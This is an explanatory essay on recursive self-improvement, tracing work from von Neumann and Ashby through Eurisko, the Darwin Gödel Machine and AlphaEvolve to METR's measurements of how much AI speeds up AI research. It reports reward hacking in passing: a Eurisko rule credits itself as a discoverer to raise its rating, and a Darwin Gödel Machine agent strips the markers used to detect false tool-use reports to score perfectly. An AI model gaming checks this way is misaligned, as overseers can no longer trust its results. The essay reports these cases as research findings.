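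New designs come from random changes to the description. A change to the part that describes A, B or C usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. A change to the part that describes D can produce a different device, D′, which later generations inherit. Most such changes do harm, but selection can preserve the few that help. The random changes bring in information from outside, so the limit on sealed programs no longer applies.

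Von Neumann guessed that a machine would need millions of parts to build anything as complex as itself, but said the number depended on how one defined the parts. Researchers later built self-reproducing machines of his type inside a computer, as patterns on a grid of cells. The first complete one, from 1995, had a body of 6,329 cells and a description of 145,315. A version from 2012 needed fewer than 13,000 cells in all. These counts don't refute his guess, since a cell isn't equivalent to one of his mechanical parts.

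Von Neumann showed that machines could in principle produce more complex ones, but he didn't show that they would become more intelligent. Self-copying alone requires much less complexity. Crystals copy their own structure, for example, but can't build anything else. Even the ability to build a wide range of machines doesn't guarantee progress. Von Neumann's design for a self-copying machine on a grid would evolve very poorly because almost any change destroys it.

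Von Neumann's machine also helps to answer an objection that Yampolskiy calls the Munchausen obstacle, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. The objection is that a machine complex enough to improve itself might be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works. But von Neumann's copier doesn't understand the description it copies, and evolution produced brains without understanding anything. A designer that works by training and testing needs to recognise a better result, but may need to know very little about how it works.

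### The environment as a second designer

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby addressed the objection that a machine can do only what its designer made it do. In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, he compared it to a mistake that a medieval engineer might have made. The engineer knew that no lever gives out more work than a person puts in, and could have concluded that no machine would amplify human power. Yet a stoker shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running, because the coal supplies most of the energy and the stoker's effort only releases it.

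Ashby thought that intelligence could be amplified in a similar way, because he regarded solving a problem as selecting an answer from many possibilities. The hard part is rejecting the wrong possibilities, since even a random process can easily produce the right one. He calculated that the random collisions of molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, would spell out a particular 13-symbol equation over 100,000 times a second.

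Selection can happen in two stages, with a small choice leading to a much larger one. Suppose someone needs a plumber and chooses between the two they know, which is a one-bit choice. Their secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the telephone directory, which is a choice of log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits. The extra information comes from the directory, without which the secretary would be no help.

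Ashby had built a machine, the homeostat, that worked on this principle. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle that was supposed to settle in the middle. Whenever the needles didn't settle there, the machine changed its internal connections, drawing on about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. He had set the goal and supplied the combinations, but he didn't know which ones would work.

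In an earlier paper, he asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer. According to the introduction to the reprint, his answer was that a machine that learns from experience can eventually show more design than its designer put in, because the environment has added information. Its true designer is the person and the environment together. In terms of description length, the environment supplies the data x that raises the limit from K(p) + c to K(p) + K(x) + c.

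Ashby recognised that blind search could take far too long. If a problem has 1,000 components with 100 possible settings each, testing every combination would take 100¹⁰⁰⁰ trials. If the machine can test each component separately, it needs only 100,000 trials, which would take just over a day at one per second. His method therefore depends on whether the problem divides into parts, and progress in McNerney and colleagues' model of interdependent components depends on the same thing. His method also needs a test for a good answer. The homeostat's test was simple, because anyone could see whether the needles were in the middle, but a test for a more intelligent successor is much harder to design.

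### How computation creates structure

AlphaZero improved with no environment in Ashby's sense except the rules of the game. Its description length barely grew, because its short training program and the rules are enough to reproduce its parameters. Finzi and colleagues take this as a sign that description length measures the wrong thing. Reproducing the parameters would take thousands of hours of computation on Google's AI chips, so having the program is very different from having the trained network.

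A sealed program can create something new when novelty is measured by epiplexity, which assumes an observer with limited computing power. Computation can also create apparent randomness. If secure random-number generators exist, as cryptographers conjecture, a program can turn a seed of a few hundred bits into a million bits that no efficient method can distinguish from coin flips. These bits have almost no structure to learn. In the earlier experiments with cellular automata, rule 30 produced apparent randomness and rule 54 produced learnable structure.

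Two further experiments show that a model can learn methods that the program that generated its data never used. In the first, the researchers started with a random row of 32 cells and applied rule 30 four times. They gave a model the starting row with some cells hidden and had it predict the final row. The program only has to apply the rule, but to predict the final row well, the model has to work out what the hidden cells could have been. With h cells hidden, there are 2ʰ possibilities, and the compute the models needed grew exponentially with h, which is consistent with trying every possibility and ruling out those that don't match. Hiding a few cells increased the amount of structure the model learned.

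The second experiment used a random table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols would follow each of the others. A short program used the table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The researchers then removed the entries for some of the symbols and gave the model the incomplete table followed by the sequence. To predict well, the model had to use the remaining entries and estimate the missing ones from how often symbols had followed one another earlier in the sequence. Its final accuracy matched what these two methods can achieve together. The model learned more structure when part of the table was missing than when it had the whole table or none of it. The program that generated the sequence had no method for estimating probabilities, because it had the full table.

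Finzi and colleagues quote a comparison by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name in a detective story, a reader has to work it out from the clues, but the author may have picked the murderer first and then written the clues. A model trained on such stories might learn a kind of reasoning that the author never had to do.

The researchers think there is probably no fixed limit on how far the structure in a program's output can exceed the program's length, but they haven't proved this. They have proved a much weaker result. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, the amount of structure in some kinds of data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. Logarithmic growth is far slower than the growth they measured in natural data.

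For premise 3, this means that a machine can generate data from simple rules and use it to train a successor that has learned more than the machine had. AlphaZero did this repeatedly through self-play. Its chess improved, but the training program people had written stayed the same, so AlphaZero became no better at designing learning systems.

### Hall's question about unlimited improvement

A machine that can design a better one might still reach a level it can't pass. Hall asked whether some level of ability lets a system improve itself without limit, and called this "universality". He had in mind the theory of computation, in which any computer above a low threshold can run any program, given enough time and memory. Sceptics who speak of a "bootstrap fallacy" deny that learning has a similar threshold.

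Hall gives three arguments on the sceptical side:

- Animals learn, but each species has a clear ceiling. People learn quickly as children and then settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world, with no runaway improvement.
- AI researchers had tried to build self-improving programs for half a century, and all of them had stalled. Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning people wanted, but they too ran out of steam.
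- Every learner needs a bias, meaning a tendency to prefer some explanations to others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow. A weak one makes it general, but too slow for large problems.

On the other side, Hall notes that evolution searches through possible designs much as AM did, yet it didn't stop at single-celled life. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, but only humans developed advanced technology, which suggests that human ancestors crossed some mental threshold. He also cites an ideal method of prediction that finds every regularity in any data. No computer can run it, but he sees no barrier to ever better approximations. He finds the scientific community the most convincing example, because science as a whole seems to have no upper limit on what it can learn, even though individual scientists forget, get set in their ways and die.

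Later theory has supported the argument from bias more than the others. Legg's theorem confirms that every computable predictor has a blind spot, a sequence it can't learn. But a blind spot doesn't stop a designer from improving the predictor. For example, a predictor that repeats the last bit fails on 101010…, and a designer can fix this by adding a check for alternating bits. The new predictor will fail on some other sequence, but the designer can fix that failure too.

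A sealed program could even make these repairs to itself forever, learning one more sequence each time. By the output premise, though, it would never learn all the sequences of a much higher description length, so this endless improvement could amount to very little.

Hall replies to the argument from bias that a community can try many biases, even if each member has only one. He concludes that universality is possible and that the scientific community has it, although an average person may fall slightly short. He adds that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that works like a scientific community.

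The history of science shows that a group can achieve far more than any of its members, but it is weaker evidence for improvement without limit. Over the centuries, science has gained more researchers, more money and better instruments, so its progress doesn't show what a community could achieve with fixed resources. Scientists also learn from experiments, which makes nature a second designer in Ashby's sense. A few centuries of progress can't rule out a ceiling that science hasn't reached. A community of AI systems might also lack the variety that Hall's argument depends on, because copies of one model share the same biases.

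Hall expected any takeoff to be slow because it would require a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists. He also thought programming was one of the least developed areas of AI, and predicted that the first human-level systems would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That prediction was wrong, since programming became one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI systems did well.

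## Programs built to improve themselves

The most direct way for a program to improve itself is to rewrite its own code, and since the 1970s researchers have built programs that try this. These programs test premise 2, because a more capable version should also be better at making the next change, and premise 3, because a machine designs each new version.

### AM and Eurisko

Before he started Cyc, Lenat wrote AM (1976), a program that looked for new ideas in mathematics. It began with concepts from elementary set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, explains how one of these heuristics led to the prime numbers. If some but not all examples of one concept were also examples of another, the rule was to define the overlap as a new concept. AM found that some ways of factorising a number consist of exactly two factors, defined that group, and looked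 at which numbers belonged to it. These were the primes. It then tried adding primes together and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

AM could change its concepts but not its heuristics, which also rated how interesting each new concept was. Each concept was a short piece of Lisp code. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) concludes that AM worked largely because Lisp, a programming language, is so close to mathematics that small changes to short Lisp programs often produce meaningful ideas. For example, replacing "set" with "list" in AM's definition of a set whose members are all sets gives a list whose members are all lists, which also makes sense. As AM built on its own discoveries, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Small changes to these longer definitions rarely produced anything useful, and AM's progress stalled.

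Lenat had first blamed a lack of heuristics suited to the new fields that AM opened up. His next program, Eurisko, therefore treated heuristics as concepts that other heuristics could rewrite. He describes one such attempt:

1. One heuristic had often succeeded. A second heuristic said that anything with such a record was worth generalising.
2. Eurisko made a copy of the first heuristic and replaced "and" with "or" in the test of whether it might be relevant.
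3. The copy claimed to be relevant much more often but was never truly relevant any more often, so Eurisko deleted it.
4. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It gave each one a limited chance of being followed and recorded the results. One rule that survived said never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

It took Lenat years to reach this point. The early heuristics had conditions and actions that could each fill more than a page of code, and changing them almost always produced useless rules. Lenat and Brown stress in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* how much depends on how a program represents its ideas. Lenat divided each heuristic into many small fields with specific purposes, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Small changes then often made sense again. To keep the pieces short, Eurisko also had to invent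 new kinds of field, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under rules that fill over a hundred pages. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. Most entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 large ships, a design the game's makers had calculated to be the best. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left it with 81 ships against 15, and after four exchanges it had 46 against 1. Eurisko won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet, partly by reusing a general rule from the year before that designs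 should be nearly, but not quite, extreme.

Lenat helped Eurisko do this. He entered 146 concepts for the game by hand, and after about every 12 hours of running he removed rules that looked wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40 per cent, and thought neither could have won alone. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, an online discussion, suspects that even 40 per cent is too generous because Lenat was promoting his program. Still, Eurisko found most of the unusual designs, so it contributed something Lenat had not thought of.

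Eurisko's attempts to improve its own workings were less successful. Lisp has a fast test of whether two things are identical and a slower test of whether they are equal. Eurisko learned that the fast test could sometimes replace the slow one and made that substitution in its own code. This occasionally helped but usually caused bugs. Changes to the code that controlled its overall operation always caused bugs. Lenat compared large programs to structures with thousands of parts in unstable equilibrium. This fits the model by McNerney and colleagues, in which random changes are rarely improvements when parts depend on one another.

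Eurisko could also interfere with how it rated its own rules. One new rule quickly reached nearly the maximum rating. Lenat found that the rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. He eventually solved this by protecting a small part of the code so that Eurisko couldn't change it.

Eurisko made much less progress in mathematics than in Traveller. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics, but none of these was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat thought people had already explored elementary mathematics too thoroughly. Another limit, which LessWrong's page on Eurisko emphasises, was that each new subject needed many hand-written concepts and heuristics. This limit led Lenat to Cyc.

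Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, found a further problem in AM. The rule that led it from sets to numbers could recognise only a few fixed kinds of pattern. Its output contained none of them, so the rule worked once but could not be applied to its own results. Haase concluded that a discovery program stalls unless it can use its new concepts to make further discoveries.

These explanations are plausible, but researchers did little to test them. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up experiments to find out why it succeeded and why it stopped. Lenat also kept Eurisko's code largely to himself. It turned up in public archives only after his death in 2023, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*.

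### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would never make a harmful change to itself by mistake. It contains a formal description of its own code, hardware, environment and goal. One part of the program searches for proofs. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, but only after proving that making the change now serves the goal better than continuing to search. This condition stops it from accepting a small gain that would rule out a larger one.

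If the description is correct, every rewrite is an improvement on average, but the proofs are hard to find. To prove that a new tool will help a language model fix more bugs, the machine would need exact premises about the model's billions of parameters and the bugs it will encounter. The logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine, proved that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so there could be real improvements that the machine can never prove. Nobody has built a Gödel machine that usefully improves itself on a practical problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes it as a theoretical endpoint that Schmidhuber proposed decades before any system could plausibly attempt it.

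### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced proof with testing in the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It improves a coding agent, a language model that works in a loop with tools for reading, changing and running code. The language model stays fixed. The machine edits only what Chen and colleagues call the harness, everything around the model, such as its instructions, tools, memory and control code.

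The first agent could do little more than run commands and edit files. Each cycle then works as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours those with high scores and those with few offspring so far.
2. A language model reads the records of the parent's attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement. The edited copy is the child.
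4. The child attempts a small set of tasks. If it does well, it goes on to a larger set.
5. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The useful changes included viewing selected lines instead of whole files, and making several attempts at a problem before choosing the best. These changes also helped when the researchers switched the agent to other language models. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000.

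Two control experiments tested where the gains came from. In one, the first agent made all the edits, so improved agents never worked on their successors. The best score was then 39 per cent instead of 50. This is direct evidence for premise 2, since agents better at programming were also better at improving agents. The evidence is modest, because the difference is about 22 of 200 tasks. In the other control, the system kept no archive and always modified the latest version. It reached only 23 per cent, which suggests that some of the best agents descended from versions that did not look promising at the time.

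The Darwin Gödel Machine supports premise 3 only in a narrow sense. It produced agents that did better than the one people had written, but every agent relied on the same model, which the machine could not improve. The later rise in SWE-bench scores came with newer models, which companies trained by other means.

The machine could also cheat. When the researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, one agent removed the markers the researchers used to detect false reports. It got a perfect score without solving the problem, much as Eurisko's rule had raised its own rating.

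### Successors in 2026

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, posted in late 2025, Wenyi Wang and colleagues questioned how the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents. They found that an agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be, so their system judges a parent by the results of all its descendants so far. It produced better agents than earlier self-improving systems while using less computing time. One of these agents, running on GPT-5, matched the best human-designed agents on a smaller version of SWE-bench. This complicates premise 2, because agents that scored higher on programming did not always produce better descendants.

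*Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, goes a step further by letting the system edit the procedure that proposes and makes its changes. This matters most outside programming, because getting better at a task such as reviewing scientific papers doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code, as getting better at coding may. The system added tools such as a lasting memory and a record of past performance, which also helped it improve at new kinds of task. The researchers still supplied the tasks and the tests.

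Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside test, from open-ended self-improvement, in which it also changes the criteria for improvement or the mechanism that produces it. Nearly all the work they found is bounded, and systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review are very rare.

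A few systems also change the model. TTT-Discover, from January 2026, continues to train a model while it works on a single problem. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that TTT-Discover made a calculation used by AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, run over 15 per cent faster than the best human version. Engineers who had set the problem said that its strategy was similar to the best human ones but better executed. The extra training is meant to solve the single problem, not to produce a more capable general model.

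### AlphaEvolve and the systems behind it

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, improves the software and hardware that AI models run on. A person supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Google's Gemini models propose changes, AlphaEvolve runs and scores the results, and the better programs become examples for the next round.

Some of these programs helped to train and run Gemini itself. Cunningham and Shetty report that AlphaEvolve sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, and that a better way of assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips.

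The 23 per cent speed-up cut Gemini's total training time by only about 1 per cent. A calculation that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time, so this one must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training. Alexander Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve, called such gains moderate and said they take months to feed back into the next version. AlphaEvolve's models did help to speed up the training of their successors, which completes the loop, but a 1 per cent saving does little to make those successors better designers.

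In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent try to improve the training of a small language model, in a project called autoresearch. Each experiment ran for about five minutes on one chip. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. Karpathy had missed these improvements when he tuned the program by hand. But he did not consider them groundbreaking research, since many were small adjustments to numerical settings. He also found the agent overly cautious with open-ended ideas.

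### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation for this pattern of quick but limited gains. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, slowly. An agent is a short robot that picks the low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the others. Let

- λ be the share of apples within the agent's reach,
- x_H and x_A be the amounts spent on people and on agents,
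- r_H and r_A be the rates at which that spending finds apples.

The share of apples left on the tree is then

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H).

The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 20 per cent of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. If $1,000 spent on people finds 9.5 per cent of all the apples, the same amount spent on the agent finds 12.6 per cent. With $5,000, people find 39 per cent, while the agent finds 19.9 per cent, which is nearly all it can reach, so another $5,000 adds only about a tenth of a percentage point. The best plan is to spend about $800 on the agent, at which point the next dollar would find as many apples spent on either, and the rest on people.

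In this model, a new agent gives progress a one-time boost instead of making it permanently faster. When people take over again, they find the same fraction of the remaining possible improvements per dollar as before. A more capable agent provides another boost by finding improvements that earlier agents could not. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that the agents of early 2026 could improve a well-optimised program by as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the same agent twice would not double that improvement.

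They also consider what happens if the apples make the robot taller, meaning that improvements in AI research produce more capable agents. Let f be the density of apples just above the robot's reach, and β the height it gains from each unit of apples. With human work held fixed, growth sustains itself only if

f × β > 1.

If each unit of extra height leads to 1.2 more units in the next generation, the robot keeps growing faster. If it leads to only 0.8, the later gains from that unit total four units, and growth dies out. Which happens depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain undiscovered, and that number cannot be calculated from the model.

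The researchers call this version a proof of concept, and it leaves out some ways that progress could continue. For example, a human discovery can create new easy improvements for agents to find, and people can use agents as assistants. The gap between shallow and deep improvements still shows in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Two contributions by AI systems cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, while Muon, a training method that people invented during the competition, cut it by 21 per cent.

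### How much an agent's work is worth

METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, used the same competition to compare how much progress agents and people make for the same spending. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress, with the agent ahead on smaller budgets and the person ahead on larger ones. If agents stayed ahead at every budget, the measure would no longer apply, and by many definitions AI research would be automated.

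Contestants in the speedrun all use eight H100 chips and must reach the same loss on the same kind of text. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. To estimate the cost of progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. These records took about 140 hours in total and produced a combined improvement of 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record and adjusted its results using the interviews. The final estimate was 16 hours per percentage point, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

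METR then had six AI models start from a record set in March 2026 and spend up to $10,000 each over up to five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but repeated tests showed that they had only selected lucky runs. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

| Model | Final improvement | Horizon if people need $1,000 per 1% | $2,500 per 1% | $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
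| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The estimated cost of human work heavily affects the horizons but not the improvements. Even the best agent achieved only about as much as one or two typical human contributions. METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

Some of the agents' gains were also too fragile to keep. GPT-5.5, for example, stopped updating part of the network when its loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas, but these accounted for only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", but was most impressed by GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that feeds text to the chips.

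METR's comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs, while the estimate for people left out computing costs. METR thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, but that lower costs would probably not have let them find larger improvements. The starting record also included some work by AI, so agents may have found some of the easier improvements before the test began. However, if the companies had trained their models on this competition, the results would overstate what the models can do on unfamiliar research.

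Newer models have also overtaken the ones METR tested. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games, compared with 1.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. In the apple-picking model, such a jump could bring many more improvements within reach, but we can't tell how many from a score on unfamiliar games. METR also tested agents only when they worked alone, and people who choose the ideas and leave the experiments to agents might do better than either people or agents working alone.

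## How far AI speeds up AI research

Programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine tested premise 2, that a more intelligent machine is a better designer of machines, on narrow problems with automatic scoring. AI companies provide a broader test because their researchers use each new model for much of the work of building the next. The companies publish figures on the code that models write, the research tasks they complete and how productive researchers feel. None of these figures measures how fast the models improve, and one can be large while the next is small.

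Amdahl's law accounts for part of the difference. If writing code takes 30 per cent of a researcher's time and an AI system does nine tenths of that work, the researcher saves 27 per cent of their time and gets only 1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.37 times as much done. If the laboratory's chips can run only as many experiments as before, progress on the models may speed up by less than that. The share of code a system writes can also understate its effect, since a system that suggested one excellent idea could speed up progress while writing hardly any code.

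### Code written by AI

In a securities filing in October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. The effect on research was apparently much smaller. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic credited Claude in its August risk report with a "large majority" of the code added to its main software, but did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

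In a LessWrong post, Thomas Kwa of METR considered what a rise in code output implies about productivity. Some of his colleagues dispute the post's assumptions. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If each advance requires code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double the number of advances and the amount of code. A 45-fold rise is impossible under those assumptions, so at least one must be wrong.

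Now that code is easier to produce, it may be replacing some of the thinking. For example, a researcher might test ten ideas instead of working out which is best. If progress were proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work, 45 times the code with the same amount of other work would produce about 6.7 times the progress. Another possibility is that most of the extra code is of little use, because people now ask for programs that they would not have bothered to write. A commenter on Kwa's post described something similar in product development, where AI made it easier to try out ideas but good ones turned up about as often as before. The amount of code is consistent with both explanations.

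### Research tasks completed by AI

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, by September 2026. It announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had met this goal. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken.

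OpenAI's update *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for work of four to eight hours. The rates varied greatly by type of work, according to the company's figures and others from the same update reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

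| Work given to agents | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| *Broad categories* | |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| *Particular tasks* | |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

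A research project needs several of these steps to go right. Suppose an agent has to build a training environment, launch a run, monitor it and analyse the result. If failures are independent, the probability that it completes all four unaided is 0.29 × 0.35 × 0.79 × 0.58, or about 5 per cent. A person who intervenes at the right time can rescue many of the other attempts. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

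The success rates also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. OpenAI warns in the update that if staff learn which tasks agents handle well and stop giving them the others, the rate rises even if the agents stay the same. But its September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, which would lower the rate, so the net effect is unknown.

High-level planning was a minimal share of what agents produced, and people still supplied most of the important ideas. In Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI researchers describe where the ideas for two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they had developed some ideas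 in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These are a few people's recollections, but they are the most direct evidence of AI contributing research ideas, which code counts and success rates don't measure.

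In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research in August, with people supervising, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so any tendency for Claude to overrate its contribution would inflate the figure. If the work Claude led took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74).

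### How productive researchers think they are

Researchers' own estimates are far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had estimated about half that. The answers came from interviews and informal polls on the company's messaging system. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them and because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

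METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. It objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how badly people judge speed-ups from AI. An earlier Anthropic system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, reported a median speed-up of 2 times among heavy users and a mean of over 3. The gap suggests that a few very high answers raised the average. In a LessWrong discussion started by wunan, one participant did not believe the figures.

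IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes METR's best-known evidence on this, a 2025 experiment. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks from large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards the programmers still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, so the slowdown is poor evidence of how AI affects programmers' speed today. Programmers may still misjudge that effect, though.

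But the programmers overestimated their speed by a factor of only about 1.4. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their estimate of 12 would still mean a true gain of more than eightfold, not twofold. A larger distortion probably comes from the comparison people are asked to make. Someone might use an agent to produce in one afternoon a set of charts that would have taken two weeks by hand, and honestly report a tenfold or twentyfold gain. But without AI, they would have made only the two most useful charts.

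OpenAI partly avoided this problem by asking 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If 60 per cent of a team with agents is as productive as the whole team without them, each person with agents does the work of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, people. The choice was hypothetical, people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, and a survey at OpenAI cannot refute one at Anthropic. Still, the two methods' answers differ sevenfold, which is a reason to measure the models' progress directly.

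### METR's assessment of Anthropic

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. They also had benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal data on training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

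The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

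The benchmark result depends on the choice of models and method. Across the alternatives METR tried, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Either would make the result for Anthropic's models alone differ from the result for the whole industry.

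Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and its internal scores rule out a single jump with its Mythos models followed by a return to its old pace. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looked only at public models could conclude that this had happened. Dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. Mythos is Anthropic's largest family of models, and a company can't introduce a larger one every few months, so if dprkay's reading is correct, the lasting acceleration is somewhat smaller than 1.9.

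An acceleration at Anthropic doesn't by itself support premise 2, because the company could have sped up by hiring more people or buying more chips. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the 80 per cent refers to the extra progress, Anthropic would now be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, compared with twice the old rate with it. AI would then have made research about 1.7 times as fast, rather than twice as fast.

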